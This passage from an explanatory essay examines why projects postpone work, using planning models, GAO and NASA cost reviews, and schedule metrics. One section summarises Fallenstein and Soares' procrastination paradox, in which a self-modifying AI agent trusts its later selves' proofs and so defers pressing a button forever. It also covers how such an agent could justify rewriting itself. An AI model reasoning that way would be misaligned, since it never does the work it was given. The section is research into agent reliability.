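The US five-year defence plan works like a window with no terminal cost, because its spending limit does not cover year 6. Planners can therefore postpone work even when they foresee the later costs. The warhead agency's staff could see those costs in their own 25-year plan, but the costs had no effect on whether the five-year budget passed. The model predicts the jump in planned spending just after the fifth year, although a real increase in the workload could also cause one.

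Biased and short-window planners need different remedies, and their plans show which is which. The biased planner always schedules the task for the next period, while the short-window planner never includes it. A charge for unfinished work therefore has no effect on the biased planner, which never expects to leave the work unfinished. A penalty on each period of delay works better. Raising the delay cost from 1 to 1.7 increases the biased planner's perceived cost of waiting to 12.04, which is enough to make it do the task. The short-window planner would still wait, because three periods of delay would total only 5.1.

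Delay can also be a sensible choice for someone who shares a job with others. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, found that agents tend to delay costly work when they want a shared task finished but would prefer to contribute as little as possible.

### Task graphs

The examples so far have one task and one decision, to act or wait, but a project offers many routes to the finish. Kleinberg and Oren represent a project as a task graph, a network in which each point is a state of progress and each link is a piece of work with a cost. The planner has to get from one point to another. At each point, the planner adds the full cost of the next piece of work to a reduced cost for everything after it, and chooses the route with the lowest total. The planner does that one piece of work, then recalculates from the new point.

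In one example, the planner counts later costs at half their value, which is the same as counting present costs double. The planner has three routes, and routes B and C begin with the same piece of work.

| Route | Cost of each piece of work | Real total | How the total feels at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 |

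The planner starts on route B. After the first piece of work, the rest of B feels like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of C feels like 2 + 8 = 10, so it switches to C, which it rejected at the start. The work totals 26, when it could have totaled 20. Route A puts the heavy work first, but the planner ends up doing it last.

The damage can be far greater than in Akerlof's story. Suppose waiting is free, the cost of a task rises by 10 percent each period, and the planner has a bias of 1.2. A task that costs 10 now feels like 12 if done now and 11 if done next period, so the planner waits. The planner makes the same choice every period because the 10 percent rise is always smaller than the 20 percent bias. After 20 periods the task costs about 67, and after 50 periods about 1,170. Kleinberg and Oren use examples like this to show that the planner's total cost can exceed that of the cheapest route by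 a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

They also proved that the excess can be exponentially large only if the graph contains a large copy of the structure in Akerlof's story, in which each state in a long chain has its own route to the goal. The planner has to pass up many chances to finish while finishing gets steadily more expensive. A project with a few large stages, or one in which delay adds a constant amount, can't produce an excess that large.

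Removing options can help a biased planner, but never an unbiased one. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course who must finish two small projects. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing the course is worth 16, and she counts later effort and rewards at half their value. She first plans to do nothing in the first week and one project in each of the other two. A week later, doing both in the last week seems like less effort (1 + 4.5 = 5.5, compared with 4 + 2 = 6), so she puts them off. In the last week the work takes 9 units of effort and she values the reward at only 8, so she drops the course.

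If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, the student can no longer leave both until the end. She does one project in the second week, when finishing feels worth it, and the other in the third. The new deadline leaves the work and the reward unchanged but removes the option that would have led her to quit.

Dividing a job into steps also helps people finish it. Suppose a job costs 75 and pays 100 at the end, and people in a large group give the future different weights, spread evenly from none to full. If the job comes in one piece, only the quarter who value the reward at 75 or more will do it. If it comes in two steps costing 25 and 50, half the group will finish, and with four well-chosen steps about 71 percent will. Kleinberg and Oren's formula for the share who finish, with the best division into *k* steps, is (1 − cost ÷ reward)^(1/*k*). Nobody starts and then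 gives up, because every step requires the same minimum weight on the future.

In the two-step version, the larger step comes last. That order suits the people in the model, who know from the start how much effort each step will take. On a project where nobody knows how much effort the second step will take, the same order would leave the uncertain work until the end.

Removing options can also backfire. Kleinberg and Oren describe a graph in which the planner reaches the goal only because it starts out intending to take a route that it later finds too demanding, and then switches to an easier one. Without the harder route, the planner never starts. They compare this planner to a person who takes up the violin hoping to play in concert halls and ends up enjoying it as an amateur. A programme that wins approval on a low estimate is similar, except that the people who approved it pay the unexpected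 cost.

A client may care about particular tasks as well as reaching the end. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) considers a planner, Alice, whose route to the finish would skip the task that matters most to her client, Bob, and asks which choices he could remove so that she does it. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Incentives for procrastinators* (1999) studies penalties instead, for a job that is more burdensome on some days than others, so waiting is sometimes right. If only the worker knows how burdensome the job is, the best available scheme typically punishes delay more heavily as time passes.

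These theorems describe hypothetical planners who know the costs. They show what effects bias can have, but they don't measure how often those effects occur. Real project managers rarely know the cost of each step, and they sometimes change plans because of new information rather than bias.

### Waiting because a later self will act

Finally, a planner can postpone forever even without a bias, a short window or a penalty for delay. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider an AI system that may change its plans, or its own program, only if it can prove that the change does no harm. They use a puzzle from a 2013 report by Eliezer Yudkowsky and call it the procrastination paradox.

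The agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when, so pressing it at any time is worth 1 and never pressing it is worth 0. The agent will press the button now unless it can prove that doing something else is worth at least as much.

The agent considers waiting for one period, after which it will be in the same position. Its later self will then either press the button, or wait because it has proved that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing. The agent accepts anything its later self proves, so waiting is worth 1 in either case, and the agent waits. It repeats this reasoning every period and never presses the button.

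The agent's mistake is to trust its own later proofs completely. Theorems by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that a logical system is inconsistent if it can prove that everything it proves is true. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that the button will get pressed. If the agent uses ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics, it can't prove that its later self is trustworthy, so it presses the button. For the same reason, it can't justify replacing itself with a new version, even one that is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares were looking for a system that could justify such a replacement without trusting itself so completely that it never presses the button.

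There are two partial solutions. The agent can give each new version a slightly weaker logic than its own, but then an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. The more promising solution makes distant rewards count for less and limits the agent's trust to claims that a computer could check one case at a time. For example, a computer could check the claim that the AI never destroys the world up to any given date, though it could never check every date. This permits an unlimited series of rewrites. Making later rewards count for less also resolves the puzzle itself. If pressing the button next period is worth only 0.99 times as much as pressing it now, waiting can never be worth more than that, so a consistent agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing now.

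A commenter in the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objected that the argument works only if the chain of later selves has no end. At each step, the argument is that a later agent will press the button, but it never specifies which one. If there is a last agent, it has nobody to leave the job to, so it presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that reasoning about the world by formal proof is unrealistic, but they expect the problem to remain without it, because a probabilistic approach ran into almost the same paradox. Their evidence is mathematical, and experiments would have to show whether trained AI systems put work off in this way.

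Most projects have both a cost of delay and a final date, so the paradox doesn't describe them literally. The closest case is a plan whose end date keeps moving, like the five-year defence plan. Each year's planners can keep deferring a cost by assuming, without proof, that later planners will find the money.

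## When postponing is reasonable

The biased planner was wrong to wait because its task never changed and each delay caused a further loss. Other tasks become easier or clearer with time, and some turn out to be unnecessary, so a good plan leaves them until later.

### What a team gains by waiting

Suppose the buoy's data radio has to work with the harbour's network, and the harbour will choose between two networks in month 5. A radio costs $40,000, and the two versions share no parts. If the team builds one in month 1, it has an even chance of having to build the other too, so the expected cost is $60,000. If it waits until month 5, the radio costs $40,000. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $20,000.

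Economists call this gain the value of waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied investments that a firm cannot undo and whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. In their simulations, under reasonable assumptions, a firm does best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost, rather than invest as soon as they exceed it, because investing early gives up the chance to find out that the investment is a bad one.

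Teams can also waste effort by fixing details too early. Boehm's *Spiral Development* (2000) describes an information system that TRW designed in the early 1980s for more than a thousand users at a large government organisation. The contract required the system to respond in less than one second. After writing 2,000 pages of requirements, TRW found that only a custom system with more than 25 powerful minicomputers could respond that fast, and that it would cost nearly $100 million. TRW and the customer then built a prototype, which showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. That allowed a simpler design costing $30 million. If TRW and the customer had left the response time open until users had tried the prototype, they could probably have avoided writing many of those pages.

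"We will know more later" is a good reason to wait only if the team can say where the knowledge will come from. In the radio example, the team will learn more by waiting because the harbour will choose a network whatever the team does. The buoy's salinity sensor is like the TRW system, where somebody had to build a prototype to learn anything. If the team leaves the sensor until month 7, it will know no more about it than it did in month 1, unless an outside supplier happens to start selling a suitable one.

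Postponing work is also easier to justify early in a project. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel thought it acceptable for the Webb project to work to a yearly budget cap before NASA approved construction, but not afterwards. A team usually cannot estimate the full cost of such a project until it has completed the preliminary design, and its main job before approval is to develop the technology far enough to make that estimate. The panel thought the Webb team had done that job, although postponing work had prolonged the early phase. When NASA approved construction, it committed itself to a total cost and a launch date, and further postponement put both at risk.

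### Which subproblem to do first

If a project has several uncertain subproblems, the team also has to decide which can wait. Suppose there are three, the project's result is worthless unless all three succeed, and the team stops at the first failure.

| Subproblem | Cost | Chance of success | Cost ÷ chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.95 | 200 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 100 |
| C | 20 | 0.50 | 40 |

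The team spends the least on average by working from the lowest figure in the last column to the highest, which here means C, B, A. It always spends 20 on C. It goes on to B half the time, which adds 5 on average, and reaches A with a chance of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which adds 4.5. The average total is 29.5. The order A, B, C averages 10 + 9.5 + 17.1 = 36.6, about a quarter more.

If all three subproblems succeed, the project costs 40 in either order. The saving comes entirely from projects that fail, because the team finds out sooner and spends less. A planner who considers only success therefore has no reason to prefer either order. According to *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (2008), research on project planning had typically made this mistake by planning only for success.

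The rule comes from work on factory inspection. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the problem to a 1959 statement by Price. A factory puts each item through several tests and rejects it as soon as it fails one, and the problem is to find the cheapest order of tests. Price's method compared every possible order, but ten tests have more than 3.6 million orders. In 1960 Mitten showed that it is enough to divide the cost of each test by the chance that an item fails it, then run the tests from the smallest result to the largest. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) with finding the same rule independently.

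Simon and Kadane (1975) studied the opposite problem, in which one success is enough, using the example of digging for a buried treasure chest at several sites. *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, by Geiger and Barnett, shows that the two problems have the same solution with success and failure exchanged. So if a team has several methods for one subproblem and needs only one to work, it should first try the method with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success.

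The proof of the rule compares two neighbouring subproblems, X and Y. Swapping them does not affect the cost of earlier work. It does not affect later work either, because the team gets there only if both X and Y succeed, which is equally likely in either order. Only the cost of the pair can change. If *c* is a subproblem's cost and *p* its chance of success, the pair costs:

- X first: *c*ₓ + *p*ₓ*c*ᵧ
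- Y first: *c*ᵧ + *p*ᵧ*c*ₓ

Doing X first is cheaper when *c*ₓ(1 − *p*ᵧ) is less than *c*ᵧ(1 − *p*ₓ). Dividing both sides by the two chances of failure gives the rule that X should go first when *c*ₓ ÷ (1 − *p*ₓ) is less than *c*ᵧ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵧ).

Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair makes the project cheaper. Starting from A, B, C at 36.6, swapping B and C reduces the cost to 33.75, swapping A and C reduces it to 29.75, and swapping A and B reduces it to 29.5, which leaves no pair in the wrong order. Swaps like these lead to C, B, A from any starting order, so no order can be cheaper.

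### When the hard subproblem is expensive

If C costs 200 instead of 20, its figure in the last column rises from 40 to 400, the highest of the three. The order C, B, A now costs 209.5 on average, compared with 190.5 for A, B, C and 190.0 for B, A, C, the order the rule gives. C is as likely to fail as before, but finding out costs so much that the team should first check whether cheaper work will stop the project. Doing the hard work first is a good rule only when it costs little to find out whether that work will fail. With these numbers, C should go first only if it costs less than 50, and last if it costs more than 100.

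The buoy's sensor is the most expensive item in the plan, but that alone doesn't justify leaving all work on it until late in the project, because a team can often learn that something will fail without finishing it. Suppose a prototype of C costs 20 and would expose 80 percent of the failures. The prototype then has a 40 percent chance of stopping the project. If the team builds it first and then does B, A and C, the average cost is 20 + 0.6 × 190 = 134, compared with 190 without a prototype. This assumes that the prototype doesn't reduce the cost of C, which is still 200. Even a prototype that exposed only a quarter of the failures would lower the average cost.

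The team should therefore postpone most of the spending on C, but it should find out early whether C can work.

### Risk-first planning

The spiral model, a method for planning software projects, applies this idea without calculating any ratios. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) describes a project as a series of rounds. In each round the team sets objectives, compares ways of meeting them, looks for the biggest uncertainties and tries to resolve those cheaply, for example with a prototype, simulation or survey. The team then does the round's work and plans the next one, and the main people involved review the results and decide whether to continue.

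TRW used the method to build software tools for its own programmers. It spent two person-months on the first round, to check feasibility, and twelve on the second. In the second round the team deliberately put off choosing an operating system. In the third it realised that several requirements depended on that choice, so it ran a small extra cycle to decide and chose Unix in time to write those requirements.

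Rolling-wave planning gives the most detail to the work that comes next, while the spiral model gives it to the work most likely to go wrong. The team behind one of the TRW tools designed the undo function in full detail because a mistake there would have been serious, but did very little design on help messages, where mistakes would have been easy to fix.

Boehm warned that inexperienced developers, or those who bid too low, may do the reverse, describing the easy parts in great detail and the hard parts hardly at all. Unless someone experienced reviews the plan, he wrote, such a project gives "an illusion of progress" while it heads for disaster. This resembles the ten-package project with the routine work first, except that the false reassurance comes from design documents instead of cost reports.

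Most of the evidence that the method works comes from people who used or promoted it. According to Boehm, every project that fully used TRW's tools raised its productivity by at least 50 percent, but he measured this against a cost model's predictions. The gain may also come more from the tools than from the way TRW planned them. The team also misjudged at least one risk. Many projects whose customers used other operating systems did not accept a Unix-based system, so fewer TRW projects used the tools than the company had expected.

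Planning in detail from the start is sometimes right. Boehm's conditions are that the team knows the requirements, understands how to build the system, and has enough time to work in sequence. The requirements must also be unlikely to change, have no serious hidden risks, and be acceptable to everyone with a stake in the system. When these conditions hold, he says, leaving the requirements unwritten is a risk.

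### Where the ordering rule breaks down

The rule depends on several assumptions, and real projects break most of them.

Some tasks have to come first whatever their ratio. Suppose C needs a test rig that costs 5 and is certain to work. Because building the rig cannot reveal a failure, the rule alone would put it last. But C cannot start without it, so the team should treat the two as one job that costs 25 and has an even chance of failing. The combined ratio is 50, still the lowest. Building the rig and doing C first costs 34.5 on average, compared with 40.4 if the team leaves both until the end. Similarly, Geiger and Barnett explain that a digger should go through an unpromising layer if a promising enough one lies beneath it.

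Kadane and Simon, in *Optimal Detection Search*, proved that the best plan under any such restrictions consists of blocks like the rig and C, with the best block first. Finding the blocks can be hard. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that the problem is NP-complete when the restrictions can take any form, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The rule also assumes that the team learns nothing about one subproblem by working on another. In practice, doing easy work first can reduce the cost of hard work. If doing A first would reduce the cost of C from 20 to less than about 15.5, the order A, C, B would be better than C, B, A. At TRW, a team designing a tool for storing programmers' documents realised that it could reuse parts of another tool. The resulting design was cheaper and more capable, and it avoided a lot of rewriting. A planner who puts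 easy work first for this reason should be able to say what the team expects to learn from it.

The best order of tasks can also change during a project as results come in. Geiger and Barnett give an example with some subproblems that must all succeed and others where one success is enough. No order fixed at the start is best in their example, because the result of one step determines which should come next. A team that postpones a task because of something it has just learned may be planning well.

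The rule can reverse when partial results have value. Agnetis and colleagues mention a related problem in which each finished job earns money and a failure blocks the jobs after it. If A, B and C each earn 10 when finished, the order A, B, C earns 22.3 on average and C, B, A earns 13.8, because A, B, C puts the safest jobs first, where a failure is less likely to block them. A buoy without a salinity sensor can still measure wind and waves. If the client would pay for that, the team has a better reason to build the hull first.

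Agnetis and colleagues show that if delay costs nothing, the only reason to run tests at the same time is to meet a deadline. Running C and B together, then A, costs 34.5 on average instead of 29.5, because the team pays for B even when C fails. The extra 5 may be worth paying on a project like Webb, where each month of delay cost about $25 million.

The chances of failure are guesses, and optimistic guesses push hard work to the end. If a team believes that C, at a cost of 20, has a 0.95 chance of success when the real chance is 0.5, it will do C last and spend 36.1 on average instead of 29.5, a difference of 6.6. The opposite mistake is less serious here. If C really has a 0.95 chance and the team assumes 0.5, it will do C first and spend 38.05 on average instead of 36.1, a difference of about 2.

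Finally, many projects continue even when something goes wrong. The ten-package project cost $140,000 in either order because the team finished it regardless. Doing the hard packages first would have saved money only if the client had used the early warning to cancel or simplify the project, or if late problems would have forced the team to redo finished work.

### Telling sound postponement from a bow wave

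A team with a good reason to postpone work can explain why waiting will make the work cheaper or less uncertain. The team keeps an honest estimate of the work in its plan, sets a date for deciding what to do, and doesn't start anything that depends on that decision until it is made.

The team has a good reason to postpone work on the buoy's radio, because the harbour will choose its network in month 5. The original plan gives no such reason for postponing the sensor, but there would be one if the team built a prototype in month 1 and left the rest of the work until the results were in. A shortage of money may make postponement unavoidable, but it doesn't make the work cheaper, so the estimate should include whatever the delay adds.

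A realistic estimate also includes the cost of problems that may not happen. Webb's budget left these out, so it was too low even before the project postponed any work. If the buoy's sensor has an even chance of costing $350,000 or $700,000, the plan should show the average, $525,000. The client can then decide in month 1 whether the buoy is worth that much.

The date matters because a good reason to postpone can expire. The reason for waiting to choose the radio disappears in month 5, so a team that still hasn't chosen one in month 7 needs a new reason to wait. Setting a date alone isn't enough, since the biased planner always intended to act in the next period. When the date arrives, the team should do the work, drop it or simplify it, and postpone it again only if it has learned something new. TRW's team postponed choosing an operating system by one round and then chose one.

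Postponing work does the most damage when other work depends on it, because each finished piece then relies on a guess about the missing one. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the US Army produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs, and they will go into storage. GAO contrasts such programmes with leading companies, which increase their spending as a product shows progress.

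Sometimes a team has to start dependent work anyway to meet a deadline. The buoy team might build the $250,000 power and electronics package before it knows how much power the sensor needs. If there is a 30 percent chance that it will have to redo half of that package, the expected cost of the rework is $37,500, and the plan should include it from the start.

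## How reviewers find postponed work and what limits it

In the ten-package project, the team did the eight routine packages first. Its reports were perfect, although it had $20,000 left to pay for $60,000 of difficult work. A reviewer at that point needs information that is not in the reports.

The to-complete performance index (TCPI), the budget for the remaining work divided by the money still to be spent, does not help here because it is 20 ÷ 20 = 1.0, the same as the CPI. Suppose the reviewer asks an engineer who has done similar work for new estimates of the last two packages, and he says $30,000 each. The project forecast becomes $140,000 and the index becomes 20 ÷ (140 − 80) = 0.33. The team has so far earned a dollar of budgeted work for each dollar spent, but from now on it would earn 33 cents.

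The engineer found the problem, and the index only expressed it as a number. GAO's rule of thumb would not have flagged it, because the rule flags a TCPI well above the CPI, and here the TCPI of 0.33 was far below the CPI of 1.0. Someone applying the rule mechanically might even conclude that the engineer was too pessimistic.

The index is more useful once a project is visibly in trouble. In GAO's example, a contractor has been producing 90 cents of work per dollar, and its forecast is not credible because it requires $1.20 of work per dollar from then on. But a team can raise its forecast just enough to pass. After the ninth package in the example, the CPI is 0.82, so a forecast of about $121,500 satisfies the rule even though the true total is $140,000.

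GAO compared 17 months of forecasts by two Webb contractors, Northrop Grumman and Harris, with its own range, and both contractors' forecasts were below the low end. Their reports also contained costs with no work performed and negative amounts of work. The contractors could explain these entries when asked (some came from replanning), but they hadn't always written the reasons down. In February 2016 NASA told them to explain every anomaly.

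### How good are independent estimates?

An independent cost estimate is a forecast by people who do not run the project. GAO's 2008 review of 20 weapon programmes allows a rough test of how accurate these estimates are. The military services first estimated total development costs at $83.6 billion, and the independent estimators at $95.2 billion. By December 2007 the expected total had risen to $114.3 billion. The independent estimators had therefore predicted a little over a third of the increase over the services' estimates, and some of the programmes still had years to run.

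Results for single programmes varied widely. The independent estimate for the Army's Future Combat System was almost right. For a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, the service estimated $1.1 billion and the independent team $1.4 billion, but the figure in 2007 was $3.6 billion.

Independent estimators have less reason to be optimistic than the people seeking approval, but they may know no more about the work. They start from the programme's own description of what it will build. Analysts told GAO that these descriptions often lacked detail, and the one for the Future Combat System was so vague that they sent it back. Programmes must supply the description at least 180 days before the decision to start development, but the formal requirements are due only about 90 days before it. For a new kind of product, there may also be nothing similar to compare it with.

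A programme can obtain the required independent estimate and then ignore it. According to the Independent Comprehensive Review Panel, NASA's review board was free to decide whether to use the independent estimators' work on Webb, and it recommended a lower figure than they did.

### Checking the schedule

A reviewer without an estimator can still examine the schedule. The Department of Defense defines several ratios for this purpose.

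The baseline execution index (BEI) is the number of tasks the team has finished divided by the number it should have finished by now. It doesn't account for how difficult the tasks are. Suppose the plan puts the two hard packages in months 3 and 4, and the team does two routine ones instead. After four months it has finished four tasks when four were due, so the index is 1.0. Splitting easy work into small tasks also raises the index. If each routine package has five tasks and each hard package has one, a team that reaches the planned finish date without touching the hard work has finished 40 of the 42 tasks due, for an index of 0.95.

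The current execution index (CEI) is the share of tasks forecast to finish in a month that did finish. If the team forecasts a hard package for month 3 and does a routine one instead, the index is 0. But the team writes the forecast, so it can move the hard package to month 9 before month 3 begins, forecast a routine package, finish it and score 1.0. A reviewer can detect both the substitution and the rescheduling by listing the tasks that the original baseline put in the first four months and checking which ones the team has finished. In this case, it has finished two out of four.

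The critical path length index (CPLI) compares the time left with the work left. It equals the length of the critical path plus its total float, divided by the length. Float is how long work can slip without delaying the finish, and it is negative when the project is going to miss its deadline. After eight routine packages are finished, the plan shows about 40 working days of work and no float, so the index is 1.0. If the two hard packages will take three months each, the path is 120 days long and overshoots the deadline by 80, so the index is (120 − 80) ÷ 120 = 0.33. As with the to-complete index, the warning appears only after someone enters a realistic estimate for the hard work.

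These ratios don't measure how often a task has moved, so the reviewer has to keep old versions of the schedule and compare them. If January's version schedules work on the buoy's sensor to start in April, February's in May and March's in June, the start is always three months away. A supplier's late part can produce the same pattern, so the reviewer needs the reason for each move. This check misses work that the first plan put last, because that work never has to move. A team can also hide a delay by deleting the task and creating a similar one under a new name.

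Comparing versions also shows which later packages have grown. The team may have pushed work into them, or it may have learned something and corrected the estimate. A package that shrinks is also suspicious, because the team may have borrowed its budget. If a package's estimate hasn't changed for a year, it may be because nobody has looked at it.

### Comparing the remaining cost with yearly funding

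For a whole portfolio, a reviewer can divide the remaining cost of all the programmes by one year's funding. The table uses figures from GAO's 2008 report, which called the trend a "fiscal bow wave."

| Year | Cost remaining for major weapons | Funding that year | Years of funding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $324 billion | $100 billion | 3.2 |
| 2001 | $234 billion | $104 billion | 2.3 |
| 2002 | $586 billion | $111 billion | 5.3 |
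| 2007 | $767 billion | $160 billion | 4.8 |

The ratio more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. A jump that sudden looks more like big new programmes joining the list than old ones postponing work, but reviewers can't tell the two apart from the ratio alone. The ratio also relies on the programmes' own cost estimates, so a department can improve it by estimating low.

### Rules that limit postponing

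Reviewers usually find postponed work after the fact. Several rules try to prevent teams from postponing it, or at least make it harder.

The Defense Department requires a team to divide a planning package into work packages before starting it. This prevents unplanned work, but the work can still be late because the team can keep moving the start date. A team can also comply by splitting the sensor's $350,000 into four monthly packages called "sensor development", parts 1 to 4, which adds dates but no way to tell whether the sensor works.

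GAO's *Continue EVM until the Program is Complete* describes teams that convert planning packages every month so that they always have six months of detailed work ahead. It warns that periods set by the calendar may leave too little detail, which is why GAO prefers to end each wave at a milestone. For the buoy, a six-month window that starts with month 4 ends with month 9, but the sensor's acceptance test is at the end of month 10. The team could plan the whole window in detail without planning the test that shows whether the sensor works. If the wave runs to the test, the team has to plan the steps that lead up to it. This helps only if the milestone requires a result, because one like "design review held" is easy to achieve on time.

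Freeze periods, in which a team needs special approval to change near-term work, discourage last-minute postponement but don't affect a team that postpones early. If the freeze covers the next two months, the team can postpone the sensor each time it is three months away, so it never enters the frozen period.

Reserves let a team solve a problem without taking money from other work. The Webb panel recommended a reserve of at least 25 percent in every year until launch. It thought the project would probably not have had to postpone work to 2009 if it had held such a reserve throughout 2008. When the panel added the cost of the known threats and a 25 percent reserve to the project's 2008 budget, the total exceeded the approved baseline by about $340 million.

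A team can meet a percentage rule for reserves by understating its budget. Suppose a project has $120 million for work that will probably cost $100 million, so it has a reserve of 20 percent. If the team omits $10 million of likely problems, the budget falls to $90 million and the reserve rises to $30 million, or 33 percent. The project now passes a 25 percent rule, although its funding and likely cost haven't changed.

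Full funding means that the plan includes enough money to carry out a programme before the programme starts. The Defense Department must certify to Congress that the money is available, but only for the years inside the five-year plan. A low estimate makes certification easy, and much of a long programme's cost can fall after the plan ends. A 2006 study for the department therefore recommended limiting development to six years, so that nearly all of it would fall inside one plan.

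GAO recommended funding all of development, and cited companies that keep projects short or pay for them in stages. Motorola told GAO it was unlikely to start a development project lasting more than two or three years. The drug company Eli Lilly, whose projects take 10 to 15 years, commits money for one phase at a time and funds that phase fully. It cancels most of its projects, and only about 1 percent of those that start early development reach the market.

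The department replied that drugs, computers and phones were poor comparisons for a fighter aircraft, and that commercial aircraft would be better. That criticism is fair, but GAO answered that the department's own policy already suggested development cycles of about five years, so the principle did not depend on the companies used as examples.

The last rule is to prove a technology before committing most of the money. In June 2026 GAO reported that leading companies hold back their largest sums until they have validated a design for a basic version of the product. It wrote that defence programmes pass early reviews by relying on "paperwork and promises". For example, the Navy had exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for its Constellation-class frigates before completing the basic and functional design. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled the long-delayed GPS control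 system because it doubted the system could deliver enough in time.

Teams can meet this rule on paper by testing something easier than the real product, as happened with Webb's cooler. Incentives for on-time delivery can be just as loose. Under one for the F-35, the contractor could deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

### Budgeting to a confidence level

A single cost figure doesn't show the client how likely the project is to stay within it. An alternative is to estimate a range of possible costs and set the budget at a chosen confidence level. If the estimates are right, a project budgeted at 70 percent confidence has a 70 percent chance of costing no more than its budget.

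Suppose the manager of the ten-package project thinks each hard package will cost either $10,000 or $30,000. The budget she needs depends on how likely she thinks the higher cost is, and on whether the two hard packages tend to both cost that much when one does.

| Manager's belief | Chance of $100,000 | Chance of $120,000 | Chance of $140,000 | 70% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
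| Even chance for each, unrelated | 25% | 50% | 25% | $120,000 | $140,000 |
| Even chance that both are expensive, otherwise neither | 50% | 0% | 50% | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| 10% chance for each, unrelated | 81% | 18% | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In the last row, the manager has followed the method fully, but even the 80 percent budget is $40,000 short. Webb's history is similar. In 2008 NASA's managers thought the project had a 70 percent chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. The panel later concluded that the project had no chance of meeting the schedule or the yearly budgets.

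Since 2009 NASA has required large projects to calculate a joint confidence level, which covers cost and launch date together. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) describes the method. The team starts with a schedule of all remaining work and attaches costs to it, separating those that grow with time, such as salaries, from those that don't, such as materials. It adds known risks, each with a probability and an effect, and a range for every uncertain duration and cost. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times with random values from those ranges. The team looks for a budget and a date that 70 percent of the simulations would both meet.

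NASA bases its public commitment on the 70 percent level and normally funds the project to at least the 50 percent level. Headquarters holds the difference and can move it between projects. Before the policy, headquarters kept only limited reserves, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Sharing works less well for a programme with a single project, because there are no other projects to borrow from. The Webb panel recommended 80 percent because the telescope was in a portfolio with little flexibility.

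### The Defense Department's objection to cost ranges

The Defense Department normally gave decision makers one cost estimate, with an expected 50 percent chance of being enough. The 2006 study recommended 80 percent. GAO doubted that a higher level would help if the underlying estimate was poor, and in 2008 recommended that every estimate at a major decision show a range of likely costs.

The department rejected the recommendation, which it took to mean simulations like NASA's. It said that most versions of the method assume the costs of different parts of a project are unrelated. In practice a problem in one part often raises the cost of others, so the calculated range is too narrow and misleads its users. The department added that its independent estimators already examined risks, and reported ranges when a programme was too poorly defined for a single figure, as they had for the Future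 Combat System. It did not want to prescribe one method for every decision.

GAO replied that it was not recommending any particular method, and that a single figure gave decision makers little insight into the risks.

The department was right about the danger. In the table, a manager who wrongly assumes that the hard packages are unrelated sets a 70 percent budget of $120,000 when she needs $140,000. But this is a reason to include the connections between packages, as NASA requires its projects to do. Leaving out the range hides the same uncertainty completely. The stronger practical objection, which GAO took from an Air Force handbook, is that officials have to budget a specific number of dollars. A confidence level meets that objection by turning the range into one number.

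### Has NASA's policy worked?

In the inspector general's early results, five of the ten projects launched after a joint confidence analysis finished within their budgets, and only two exceeded them by more than 10 percent. The ten projects averaged less than 2 percent over budget. In the decade before the policy, 17 of 20 comparable projects went over budget, and average cost growth was 53 percent.

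Some of that improvement comes from the choice of starting point. NASA had already raised the budget of its Mars Science Laboratory from $969 million to $1.72 billion before the analysis, so the project counts as 3 percent over budget instead of about 83 percent. Most of the ten projects were also smaller and simpler than those that followed. Managers of MAVEN, a Mars orbiter that finished 17 percent under budget, credited mature technology and stable leadership rather than the analysis.

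Later studies have produced conflicting results. Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule*, compared science missions before and after NASA began requiring probabilistic budgets, and concluded that the policy had reduced cost and schedule growth. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions that had a joint confidence analysis with 25 that did not. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0 percent with the analysis and 27.5 percent without it, and schedules grew by 29.1 and 27.7 percent respectively.

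Prince, a cost manager at NASA, measured cost growth from each project team's own estimate at the preliminary design review. NASA's official baseline is usually higher because it includes the reserve recommended in the confidence analysis. For one set of 13 missions, costs grew by an average of 20.4 percent from the teams' estimates but only 4.5 percent from the official baselines. The policy probably led NASA to set aside enough money to cover the teams' optimism, rather than making their estimates more accurate. The extra money still helps against a bow wave, because a team with enough reserve has less need to postpone work.

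Prince's test could also have missed a moderate benefit. Cost growth varied so much between missions that the policy would have had to reduce it by roughly 20 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. There was weak evidence that missions with the analysis spent relatively more before construction, which might mean they resolved more problems early.

The inspector general also found that project teams could complete the analysis without learning much from it. Some chose a confidence level to match the estimate they already had. The software kept no record of changes to the inputs, so a reviewer couldn't see whether a team had adjusted them until the answer looked reasonable. NASA rejected a recommendation to add such a record, though it agreed to work with the software suppliers on other checks. The technical members of one review board spent a couple of hours on the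 analysis, while those on another spent several days.

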